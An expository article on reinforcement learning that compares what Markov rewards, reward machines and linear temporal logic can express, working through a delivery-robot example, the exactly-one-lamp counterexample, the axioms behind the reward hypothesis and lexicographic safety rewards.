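# Expressive power of temporal logics, reward machines and Markov rewards compared

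## Tasks, traces and what it means to express a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. The designer usually defines the score by attaching a number, called a reward, to each step, and the agent tries to make the sum of these numbers large. The designer can instead write a small automaton that outputs rewards as events occur, or a formula of temporal logic, a language for stating what must happen over time. The expressive power of a formalism is the range of tasks that a designer can state in it.

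The reward hypothesis is the widely held view that anything people mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this view in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for rewards that depend only on the latest step, and found tasks that no such reward can express. They first distinguish the task from the signal that conveys it to the agent. This distinction matters for any comparison of formalisms, because what a formalism can express depends on how a task is defined.

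### A delivery robot

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a starting state, and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), the chance of landing in s′ after taking action a in s. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Textbooks usually count the reward as part of the MDP, but *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) separates the reward from the environment so that the same environment can be paired with objectives from different formalisms.

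Suppose a robot works in a building with a dock, a store room, a hall and an office. Its state records its location and whether it has a parcel. From the dock it can wait, go to the store room (where it picks up a parcel), or go to the hall. From the store room it can take the corridor straight to the office, go through the hall, or cut through the packing area, where it hits a shelf and gets stuck permanently. The hall leads only to the office, where the robot stays permanently. We assume for now that every move succeeds.

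A policy gives the probability of each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state if the policy is stationary, and may depend on everything so far if it is history-dependent. A run is an endless sequence of states and actions, and the policy and MDP together determine how likely each run is. The robot has nine deterministic stationary policies, because it has three choices at the dock and three in the store room. These produce only five distinct behaviours, since a robot that never fetches a parcel never uses its store-room choice.

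Formulas and automata usually work on atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no facts, rather than on raw states. This example has three: *pickup* on entering the store room, *delivery* on entering the office (with or without a parcel), and *collision* on hitting the shelf. The labelling function L maps each step (s, a, s′) to the set of propositions true at that step, and the resulting sequence of sets is the trace. The corridor route produces {pickup}, {delivery}, and then empty sets forever. Some definitions label only states, but Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, label whole steps because that makes it easier to refer to events such as movement.

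A specification over labels cannot distinguish behaviours that the labels don't distinguish. If the robot had no *collision* label, a crash and an endless wait in the store room would produce the same trace. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) therefore requires the labelling function to preserve enough of the history in the traces to determine the reward and the end of the episode. Subramani and colleagues avoid the problem by treating every possible transition as its own proposition, which loses no information but ties each formula to one environment. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), the labelling function is initially unknown, and the learner has to infer it together with the reward machine.

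### One task in three formalisms

The robot's task is to fetch a parcel, then deliver it, and never collide.

A Markov reward is a function R(s, a, s′) of the latest step. The discounted return of a run is

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its expected return, and an optimal policy has the highest value. For the robot, pay 1 for the step into the office with a parcel on board and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.9 the corridor route, which delivers on the second step, is worth 0.9, and the route through the hall, one step longer, is worth 0.81. This works only because the state records the parcel. If it recorded location alone, the step from hall to office would look the same loaded or empty, and a Markov reward would have to pay the same for both.

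A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that maps the current state and the next set of labels to a new state. It accepts a finite trace if reading that trace leaves it in an accepting state. Four states are enough for the robot's task: *empty*, *loaded*, *done* and *failed*. A pickup leads from *empty* to *loaded*, a delivery leads from *loaded* to *done*, and a collision leads from any state to *failed*, which has no exit. Only *done* is accepting. The sets of finite traces that such automata recognise are the regular languages.

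A reward machine has states and transitions like an automaton, but it outputs rewards instead of a verdict. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define each machine state as outputting a whole Markov reward function to use at that moment. In their "simple" version, the machine outputs a number that depends on its state and the current labels. Their running example is an agent that must bring coffee to an office without breaking the decorations, and the robot's machine has the same structure. It starts in state u₀, moves to u₁ on a pickup, and from u₁ gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and stops. A collision stops it with no reward. The machine's state records whether the robot has picked up the parcel, so the environment's state doesn't have to, but the policy must then have access to the machine's state. A machine without terminal states runs forever, and a machine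 with a single state can express any Markov reward.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite traces. Alur, Bansal and colleagues, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, build its formulas from atomic propositions with "or", "not" and two temporal operators: ○φ (φ holds at the next step) and φ U ψ (φ holds until ψ does, and ψ does at some point). Two convenient abbreviations follow. ◇φ, "eventually φ", is short for *true* U φ, and □φ, "always φ", is short for ¬◇¬φ. The robot's task becomes

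◇(pickup ∧ ◇delivery) ∧ □¬collision.

Each run either satisfies a formula or does not, and the value of a policy is the probability that its run satisfies the formula. An automaton can likewise accept or reject infinite traces, but it needs a different acceptance condition from the one used for finite traces, because an infinite trace has no last state to check.

### Four meanings of "express"

Logicians and automata theorists usually ask whether a formalism picks out the right set of traces. By that standard, the robot's automaton and its formula are equivalent, since both admit the corridor route and the detour through the hall and exclude the other three behaviours. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses this standard to rank reward machines below LTL, arguing that they match regular expressions and cannot specify anything about an infinite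 sequence. Subramani and colleagues compare rankings of policies instead, and find that reward machines and LTL can each express something the other cannot. The two findings are compatible because one concerns sets of traces and the other concerns rankings of policies.

A reinforcement-learning researcher is more likely to ask which policies are optimal. Suppose the designer is equally happy with the corridor and the hall. The formula gives both routes probability 1 and everything else 0, so exactly the acceptable policies are optimal. The reward of 1 per delivery fails this test because the corridor has value 0.9 and the hall only 0.81, which makes only the corridor optimal. If the reward for a loaded arrival from the hall is raised to 1/0.9, about 1.11, both routes have value 0.9 and both are optimal. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, on which acceptable policies may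 differ in value as long as each is near-optimal and has a higher value than every unacceptable one. The original reward already meets this looser standard, but for some sets of acceptable policies no Markov reward does.

A Markov reward can always express a task that consists of a single deterministic stationary policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) assigns a reward of 0 to the action the policy prescribes in each state and −1 to any other. Applied to the corridor route, this reward makes that route optimal. The table shows how it affects the other routes, with γ = 0.9. Where the robot has only one available action, that action counts as the prescribed one.

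| Behaviour | Designer's ranking | 0 if wanted, −1 if not | 1 per delivery | 1 per delivery, −1 per collision | Probability that the formula holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches, takes the corridor | best | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Fetches, goes through the hall | second | −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Waits at the dock forever | third | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the office with no parcel | third | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
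| Fetches, hits the shelf | worst | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |

The recipe gives a crash the same score as a harmless detour, and a far better score than standing still. A robot that crashes is penalized for one unwanted action and is then stranded, so it can take no more, whereas a robot that stands still is penalized at every step.

Skalse and Abate point out that training in complex environments, including robotics, typically does not find the optimal policy, so the reward has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might return. They therefore treat a task as an ordering of all policies, and a reward expresses the task if it produces the same ordering. Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a grid world that has a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" specifies the best behaviour but does not rank walking into the fire against staying at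 the start.

A better Markov reward for the robot gives 1 for a delivery and −1 for a collision, which reproduces the designer's ranking of all five behaviours. No LTL formula can reproduce this ranking, because each of these policies produces a single run and a formula can only be true or false of that run. More generally, Subramani and colleagues state that LTL cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment.

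They use policy orderings as their measure throughout because an ordering contains strictly more information than a list of acceptable policies. This standard is demanding, and it captures some distinctions that nobody needs. For example, an arbitrary ordering may place one policy above another when the two differ only in states that neither ever visits.

So far the designer has known how the building works, but a learning agent is useful mainly when nobody does. Alur and colleagues therefore study translations from one specification to another that may use the states, actions, starting state and labels but not the transition probabilities. A translation preserves optimality if, whatever those probabilities are, every policy optimal for the new specification is also optimal for the old one. A policy optimal for the old specification need not be optimal for the new one, so the new specification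 may single out one of several equally good policies.

Suppose the corridor now carries a 3% chance of collision, while the hall stays safe. The hall is now the better route under the formula, since it satisfies the formula with probability 1, against 0.97 for the corridor. But the reward that previously ranked everything correctly gives the corridor 0.9 × (0.97 − 0.03) = 0.846 and the hall 0.81, so its optimal policy takes the corridor. A collision penalty of 3 would fix that, but if the chance of collision is one in a thousand, the penalty must exceed 99. In general, if the probability of getting through the corridor is p, the penalty must exceed (p − 0.9)/(1 − p). This bound grows without limit as p approaches 1, so a designer who does not know p cannot choose a penalty that is sure to be large enough. Alur and colleagues prove a more general result. For the requirement of eventually reaching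 a goal, no reward machine with discounting preserves optimality for all transition probabilities, and the same holds for the requirement of never leaving a safe set. A related theorem of Abel and colleagues shows that a task may have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

### Expressing, writing briefly and learning

Even when a formalism can express a task, the description may be too long to write down. Camacho and colleagues note that LTL formulas on finite traces can be translated into finite automata, so automata can express any task that these formulas can. However, the size of the automaton may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Camacho and colleagues add that, despite this worst case, translation tools exist and work well in practice for some fragments of LTL.

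A short specification is not necessarily learnable. Alur and colleagues distinguish two guarantees that a learning algorithm might offer. The weaker one is convergence, which means that the value of the algorithm's policy approaches the optimum in the limit. The stronger one, called PAC (probably approximately correct), sets a bound in advance on how often the algorithm will output a policy that is not close to optimal. This bound may depend on the size of the problem and the accuracy required, but not on the unknown probabilities. Algorithms with PAC guarantees exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues prove that none exist for safety specifications, even one as short as □¬collision. For a robot that patrols forever, this formula holds with probability 1 if the laps carry no risk of collision, but with probability 0 if each lap carries a risk of one in a billion. No number of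 trial laps fixed in advance is enough to distinguish these cases reliably.

Besides defining the task, a reward can include hints that speed up learning, known as reward shaping. Abel and colleagues set this second role aside, and Subramani and colleagues leave open how hard each formalism is to optimise. Practitioners often mix the two roles. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 of them included shaping in the reward. One of these rewards penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Such shaping can speed up learning but also change the ordering of policies, and the designer may notice only the faster learning.

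## Tasks that Markov rewards can and cannot express

In 2004, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton gave the reward hypothesis its usual wording, which identifies "goals and purposes" with maximising expected total reward. Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal and how much of the past can affect the reward, but the wording specifies neither.

Abel and colleagues considered only Markov rewards and defined a task in three ways. The first is a set of acceptable policies. The second is a policy ordering, which may be partial, leaving some pairs of policies unranked. Both definitions cover only deterministic, stationary policies. The third is a trajectory ordering, which ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. It can describe a task such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal within twenty.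 For each definition, Abel and colleagues proved that some environment has a task that no Markov reward expresses.

Some of the counterexamples are of little practical interest because they involve ranking policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, and such policies always have the same value. Abel and colleagues give a more natural example in a summary of the work for DeepMind's website. A robot in a grid has to go all the way round a central obstacle, either clockwise or anticlockwise. The right move depends on which way the robot was already going, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that.

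### Exactly one of two lamps

The simplest counterexample has two states and two actions. A robot alternates between room A and room B, starting in A, and on each visit sets the lamp there to on or off. The designer wants exactly one lamp on, no matter which (an "exclusive or", or XOR, condition). The state records only which room the robot is in, so there are four deterministic stationary policies. The policy (on, off) sets the lamp in A to on and the lamp in B to off, and the other policies are written the same way. The good policies are (on, off) and (off, on), and the bad ones are (on, on) and (off, off).

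The robot's choices have no effect on which room it visits next. Let w_A be the discounted number of visits to A, which is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, and let w_B be the same for B. With γ = 0.9 these are about 5.26 and 4.74. The value of a policy that does x in A and y in B is then

V(x, y) = w_A R(A, x) + w_B R(B, y).

Adding the values of the two good policies gives

V(on, off) + V(off, on) = w_A [R(A, on) + R(A, off)] + w_B [R(B, on) + R(B, off)].

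Together, the two bad policies collect the same four rewards with the same weights as the two good ones, so the two pairs have the same total value. If both good policies had higher values than both bad ones, the good pair would have the larger total, so no Markov reward can express the task, whatever the discount factor. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express a trajectory ordering that ranks the two mixed sequences of length two above the two uniform ones.

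A designer who wants *at least* one lamp on can do slightly better. A reward of 1 for each "on" gives (on, on) a value of 10, the two mixed policies 5.26 and 4.74, and (off, off) 0, so every acceptable policy has a higher value than the unacceptable one. But no reward can make all three acceptable policies equally good and (off, off) worse. If the three have the same value, then by the equality of sums (off, off) must also have that value.

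Abel and colleagues state that the exactly-one task has no Markov reward even if actions do affect movement. This follows from the policy-improvement theorem. If a policy is not optimal from every state, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good from every state. Suppose some reward put both good policies above both bad ones. Some deterministic policy is optimal from every state, and it would have to be a good one, say (on, off). If (off, on) were also optimal from every state, both actions would be optimal in both rooms, and all four policies would tie. If it were not, changing its action in one of the rooms would give a policy at least as good, but either change gives a bad policy.

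This reasoning gives an exact rule for environments in which every policy visits every state. A Markov reward can make a set of policies optimal, and all others worse, exactly when the set consists of all policies that take only permitted actions, with the permitted actions listed separately for each state. A reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for the rest achieves this. A Markov reward therefore cannot make the permitted action in one state depend on the choice in another.

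### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues found an efficient way to decide whether a Markov reward exists for a given task in a known, finite environment, and to construct one if it does. A policy's occupancy measure, ρ(s, a), is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The policy's value is the sum of R(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all states and actions. Once the occupancy measures are known, each requirement of the form "this policy is better than that one" is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can solve a system of these in polynomial time. The algorithm finds the reward with the largest margin between good and bad policies. If that margin is zero, no suitable reward exists.

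An environment with 20 states and 4 actions has more than a trillion deterministic policies, too many to compare one by one. For a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues compare the good policies only with their "fringe", the bad policies that differ from some good policy in a single state. In this environment, only 60 policies differ from any given good policy in a single state. Comparing with the fringe is enough because a series of one-state improvements leads from any bad policy to an optimal one. If the good policies are all better than the whole fringe, that optimal policy must be good, so the series must include a fringe policy. The bad policy at the start is no better than that fringe policy, and is therefore worse than every good one.

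The running time is polynomial in the length of the task description, which may be enormous, since a complete ordering of the trillion policies would have to list them all. The method also needs rewards that can take any real value. If a designer may use only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, finding a reward for a policy ordering becomes NP-hard (at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm).

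The same method works for several environments at once, by pooling their inequalities. But a task may have a suitable reward in each environment and no single reward that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues prove this with two environments in which the actions have opposite effects. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. This keeps the agent in state 1 in one environment and in state 2 in the other, so a reward that depends only on the state would have to favour different states in the two environments. The proof covers only rewards of this kind. A reward for taking the prescribed action would work in both environments here, but Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions.

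To see how often a suitable reward exists, Abel and colleagues ran the test on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting. The default environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transition probabilities, and the default set contained two policies. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward. Clearly more sets had one under the looser standard, which lets acceptable policies differ in value, than under the strict standard. The proportion with a reward fell as the sets grew and fell most strikingly as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may be specific to their environments.

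These proportions are weak evidence of how often real tasks fail, because designers do not pick policies at random. If every policy visits all four states, two policies drawn at random from the 81 available pass the strict test only when they differ in exactly one state, which happens a tenth of the time. A designer who lists the permitted actions for each state would never fail the test. The proportions do show that failures occur in more than a few contrived environments.

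A second experiment used a reward from the linear program to train an agent in the 4-by-3 grid world with the goal and the fire, where the agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The designed reward came from two acceptable policies that were extremely cautious near the fire, and the conventional reward was 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes each, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of the two policies with the designed reward, but ended slightly short of matching either with the conventional reward. The score measured closeness to the two policies used to design the reward, so the comparison favoured the designed reward. The experiment does confirm that an agent can learn from a reward constructed this way.

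### Five conditions on preferences

The results so far concern particular tasks and take the environment as given. A more general approach starts from what the designer prefers to happen. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward to a sentence and a preference to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they lead to the same preferences.

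*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) characterizes exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. It considers a designer who compares histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. The designer prefers one policy to another if, from some time onwards, the lottery over histories that it produces is always preferable. Under this assumption, the designer cannot prefer one of two policies that differ only in a state neither reaches, because both produce the same lotteries. The assumption therefore rules out the first counterexample of Abel and colleagues without using any axioms.

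The first four axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The fifth is new.

| Axiom | Requirement | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other | Having no view on whether faster deliveries make up for less privacy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Corridor over hall, hall over waiting, waiting over corridor |
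| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged | As many deliveries as possible with at most a 10% chance of collision |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Any chance of collision, however small, is worse than none |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on the step | Exactly one of two lamps on |

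The delivery robot shows how a limit on risk breaks independence. Suppose plan A delivers one parcel with no risk, and plan B delivers two on average with a 15% chance of collision. Plan B exceeds the 10% limit, so the designer prefers A. Then suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays at the dock. Plan A now delivers half a parcel on average, and plan B delivers one with a 7.5% chance of collision. Plan B is within the limit and delivers more, so the designer prefers B. Bowling and colleagues give an example of the same form for constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected sum of another above a threshold. They also show that such goals can break continuity.

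Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the first four axioms exactly when some utility function u ranks every lottery by its expected utility. The fifth axiom makes it possible to divide this utility into Markov rewards. Write t·A for the lottery A with step t placed in front. For each step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B, the designer is indifferent between these two mixtures:

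- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise.

If γ(t) = 1, a fair coin chooses between two histories, one of which has t in front, and the designer must not care which one that is. In terms of utility, the axiom amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

The two-lamp example violates this axiom. The designer prefers "off" in room B after "on" in room A, and "on" in room B after "off" in room A. Under the axiom, an earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures or leave it unchanged, but it cannot reverse a preference because γ(t) is never negative.

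The proof that the five axioms suffice is short. Give the empty history utility 0, and let the reward r(t) be the utility of the one-step history t. Applying the fifth axiom to a history h and the empty history gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Applying this repeatedly turns the utility of a history into a discounted sum of Markov rewards, r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + ⋯. Conversely, any preferences that come from such a sum satisfy all five axioms. A version of the theorem also exists in the proof-checking language Lean.

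The discount γ here can vary from step to step, and the preferences determine it. A constant γ below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and γ = 1 everywhere gives total or average reward. A value of 0 ends an episode, because nothing afterwards affects the return. If the delivery designer thinks that nothing matters after a collision, γ must be 0 for a collision but can be 0.9 for an ordinary move. The discount for a step t can be calculated from the utilities of taking it once and twice in a row, as u(t·t)/u(t) − 1, provided that u(t) is not zero.

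Whether a formalism counts as more expressive than Markov reward can therefore depend on who chooses the discount. Abel and Ho list average reward as more expressive, but it is a special case of Markov reward with a suitable discount in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues. These claims are compatible if Abel and Ho assume one fixed discount factor below 1.

The theorem settles the hypothesis only for people who accept its assumptions about preferences. Skalse and Abate find axioms of this sort difficult to use in practice. It is hard to check a designer's preferences over every pair of lotteries. The axioms are more useful for diagnosis, because a designer who knows which axiom a task violates also knows what kind of remedy to look for.

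### Safety before everything else

A strict safety rule violates the continuity axiom. Suppose the designer prefers a quick delivery to a slow one, and a slow one to a collision. Continuity implies that, for some small enough chance of collision, a gamble between a quick delivery and a collision is exactly as good as a certain slow delivery. A designer who puts safety first rejects every such gamble, however small the chance of collision.

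Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if preferences satisfy the three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms other than continuity, a utility still exists, but it is a list of numbers. The designer compares these lists lexicographically, going on to the second numbers only if the first are equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extended this result to sequences of events. In place of the fifth axiom, it assumes that past events do not affect preferences about the future, except that some events make all futures equally good. The rewards then become lists of numbers and the discounts become matrices.

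Hausner's theorem does not say how long the lists must be. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough if there is a single kind of unsafe outcome, and preferences among safe outcomes are continuous. An unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0), and a safe one has utility (0, v), where v measures how good it is. For a safe, non-final event e followed by events τ, the utility is

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ)).

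When the future is uncertain, 1 + u₁ is the probability that no accident happens, so the reward r(e) counts only in futures without one. For example, a robot that delivers a hundred parcels and then hits a shelf gets no credit for the parcels.

In their illustration, an agent has four steps to move among states, and some moves carry a 0.1 chance of an unsafe outcome. From one state, the agent gives up a high reward because the other direction is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes for the higher reward. The agent uses no fixed exchange rate between safety and reward. A lexicographic reward therefore solves the delivery robot's corridor problem, where no collision penalty was sure to be large enough without knowing p, the probability of getting through. It sends the robot through the safe hall for every p below 1.

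The drawback is that no gain in deliveries can justify any increase in collision risk. If the hall has a one-in-a-billion chance of collision and the dock has none, the robot never leaves the dock. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that people are unwilling to trade off, and that such goals may be less common in practice.

They also concede that a single number may be enough in a known, fixed environment. For a lexicographic ordering of two discounted rewards, it is enough if only deterministic stationary policies are compared. There are finitely many of these, so a large enough weight on the first reward ranks them all correctly. Skalse and Abate proved that when policies can randomise, no single Markov reward reproduces the ordering, unless one of the two rewards is constant across policies or the two rank policies in the same or exactly opposite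 ways. Randomised policies can differ arbitrarily little in the first reward and still differ substantially in the second, so no fixed weight is large enough for all of them.

Giving up continuity does not make planning much harder in principle. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, as with ordinary rewards, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. In constrained MDPs, by contrast, an optimal policy may have to randomise, and the best stationary policy can depend on where the agent starts. The proof by Shakerinava and colleagues assumes that every number in the list has a discount below 1. In the two-number safety case the discount on safety is exactly 1, so the theorem as stated does not apply unless the designer discounts safety as well.

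### Values with no common measure

A lexicographic reward still ranks every pair of outcomes. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask whether a goal must provide such a ranking. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length or mass. Happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast, may likewise have no common measure. A designer who accepts completeness, the assumption that every pair of outcomes can be ranked, rules out such cases.

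Completeness allows a designer to be indifferent between two options, which is different from being unable to compare them. Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicine faster if it carries a camera that records patients. A designer who is indifferent between this robot and a slower one without a camera should prefer the faster robot if it becomes one second faster still. A designer who cannot compare speed with privacy will probably remain undecided after that improvement.

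The hospital must choose one robot or the other, but that does not show that either is better. A designer can instead use a partial policy ordering, which requires the reward to respect only the pairs that the designer ranked, so incomparable values need not prevent the designer from finding a usable reward. The reward will still rank the remaining pairs, perhaps because of an arbitrary choice of scale, and an agent that maximises it will act on rankings that nobody endorsed. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan recommend that designers learn what the five axioms commit them to and stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they do not propose abandoning rewards.

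### Putting the history into the state

A natural reply to the lamp example is that the designer chose the wrong state. If the right action in room B depends on what the robot did in room A, the state should record the robot's last setting, which takes one extra bit. The designer can then give a reward of 1 whenever the new setting differs from the last one. Since the rooms alternate, a robot that always receives this reward keeps one lamp on and the other off, so every optimal policy produces one of the two wanted behaviours.

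The extra bit makes the task expressible without refuting the theorem, which concerns rewards and policies that depend on a given state. Adding the bit changes the state, and the robot then has 16 deterministic policies instead of four. Abel and colleagues anticipated this reply and answered that they treat the states as fixed in advance. They add that rewards on unrestricted histories are a doubtful target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

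The reply works for any preferences that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward for a step t after a history h can be the change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h). These changes add up to the utility of the whole history, so the fifth axiom is no longer necessary. In this form the reward hypothesis holds almost trivially, because the reward is just the designer's evaluation of the whole history, divided among its steps. Computing it may require remembering everything that has happened so far. With ten possible combinations of observation and action, there are 10²⁰ histories of length 20. An agent that treats each history as a separate state never meets the same state twice in a run, so it needs some further way of recognising which histories are alike.

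Memory also doesn't help with preferences that break the other axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes this distinction for the drives of living things. If an organism weighs hunger against thirst differently in different circumstances, the state can include those circumstances. But if a drive requires an expected quantity to stay above a minimum, no single reward maximised in expectation can represent it. The delivery designer's 10% limit on collisions is a similar requirement. It depends on how often collisions happen across all possible runs, which a robot can't determine from the record of its own run. Recording more history also doesn't make it possible to represent the preferences of a safety-first designer, who rejects even small risks, or an undecided designer, who can't rank some of the options.

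For tasks that need only memory, *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) works out how much is needed when decisions are made over a fixed number of steps. It merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the decision maker is indifferent between them under every shared plan for the future, and both conditions still hold after any shared next step. Under some further conditions, this gives the smallest memory that still lets a planner evaluate plans one step at a time, working backwards from the end. That memory can be much smaller than the full history, but it may be infinite, because it can include a continuous quantity such as wealth. If a designer cares only whether the robot has kept exactly one lamp on throughout, three values are enough after the first visit: the last setting was "on" with no mistake so far, it was "off"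 with no mistake so far, or the robot has already made a mistake. A finite automaton can track these values, and a reward machine can use them to assign rewards.

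## Reward machines and finite memory

Planning researchers worked on rewards that depend on history two decades before reward machines existed. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (*Rewarding Behaviors*, 1996) introduced decision processes with non-Markovian rewards, which are MDPs except that the reward depends on the whole sequence of states so far. A designer can't list a reward for each of the infinitely many sequences, so Bacchus and colleagues attached rewards to formulas. A pair φ : r gives reward r at every step where φ is true, and rewards from several formulas add up.

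Their formulas belong to a version of LTL that looks backwards, with operators such as "previously", "since" and "once" (now or at some earlier step), because a payment should depend only on what has already happened. The delivery robot's task becomes

delivery ∧ once(pickup) ∧ ¬once(collision) : 1.

Small changes to a formula can change which behaviour is rewarded. For a goal G, the formula G gives a reward at every step where the goal holds, so the agent gains by staying there. Adding "and G never held before" restricts the reward to the first success, while once(G) gives it at every step from the first success onwards. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, a first success on the second step is worth 0.9 if rewarded once, and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 under once(G). A designer can also encourage speed by attaching separate rewards to responding within one, two and three steps of a request. A response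 within one step then earns all three rewards, and one that takes three steps earns only the last.

To find an optimal policy, Bacchus and colleagues label each state with a summary of the relevant past. Their algorithm works backwards from each formula to what must have been true one step earlier. For the robot, the labels record whether a pickup has happened and whether a collision has. The result is an ordinary MDP, and an optimal policy for it is also optimal for the original problem.

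Later work changed how planners build this larger MDP. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, added the relevant facts as state variables, without listing every state. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, built only the parts the planner reaches during search. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) used the smallest automaton for each reward formula.

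Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 for a learner that does not know the transition probabilities. They proposed showing the learner the structure of the reward function, since programmers write that function anyway. Their original definition attached a reward function to each transition of the machine rather than to each state. The later switch to states loses no expressive power, because a reward function can itself depend on the latest step.

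### A run of the delivery machine

Suppose the environment's state records only the robot's location. The robot goes from the dock to the store room, then through the hall into the office, and the reward machine reads the labels as they occur.

| Move | Label | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock to store room | {pickup} | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
| Store room to hall | {} | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
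| Hall to office | {delivery} | u₁ | end | 1 |

A robot that goes straight from the dock to the hall and then to the office produces the trace {}, {delivery}. Its last move is also from hall to office, but the machine is still in u₀ and gives no reward.

The reward therefore depends on more than the latest move, but it depends only on the latest move and the machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to define a new MDP whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. Write δ for the machine's transition function and r for its payments. If action a takes the environment from s to s′, the machine moves from u to

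u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

The probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) under action a is P(s, a, s′) if u′ is the state the machine moves to, and 0 otherwise. The reward is r(u, L(s, a, s′)), which is Markov because u is now part of the state. With five locations (counting the shelf) and three machine states, there are fifteen pairs, of which seven can occur. The hall appears in two of them, with value 0 when paired with u₀ and 1 when paired with u₁.

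Every policy on these pairs has the same expected return in the new MDP as in the original environment with its machine. So any learning algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in ordinary MDPs also does so here. The learner can also learn from each move more than once. If the robot reaches the office empty-handed, the machine's rules determine what the reward for the same move would have been from u₁, so the learner can update its estimate for that case as well.

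All of this assumes that the learner can identify the machine's current state, which it may be unable to do if sensors sometimes misreport events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* handles this case by giving the learner a probability distribution over machine states.

### When finite memory is enough

A test adapted from the Myhill–Nerode theorem for regular languages determines exactly which rewards a reward machine can produce. It applies when the set of possible labels is finite and the reward depends on the trace so far. Two traces are equivalent if every continuation yields the same rewards, step by step, after both. A reward machine for a given reward exists if and only if the traces fall into finitely many equivalence classes.

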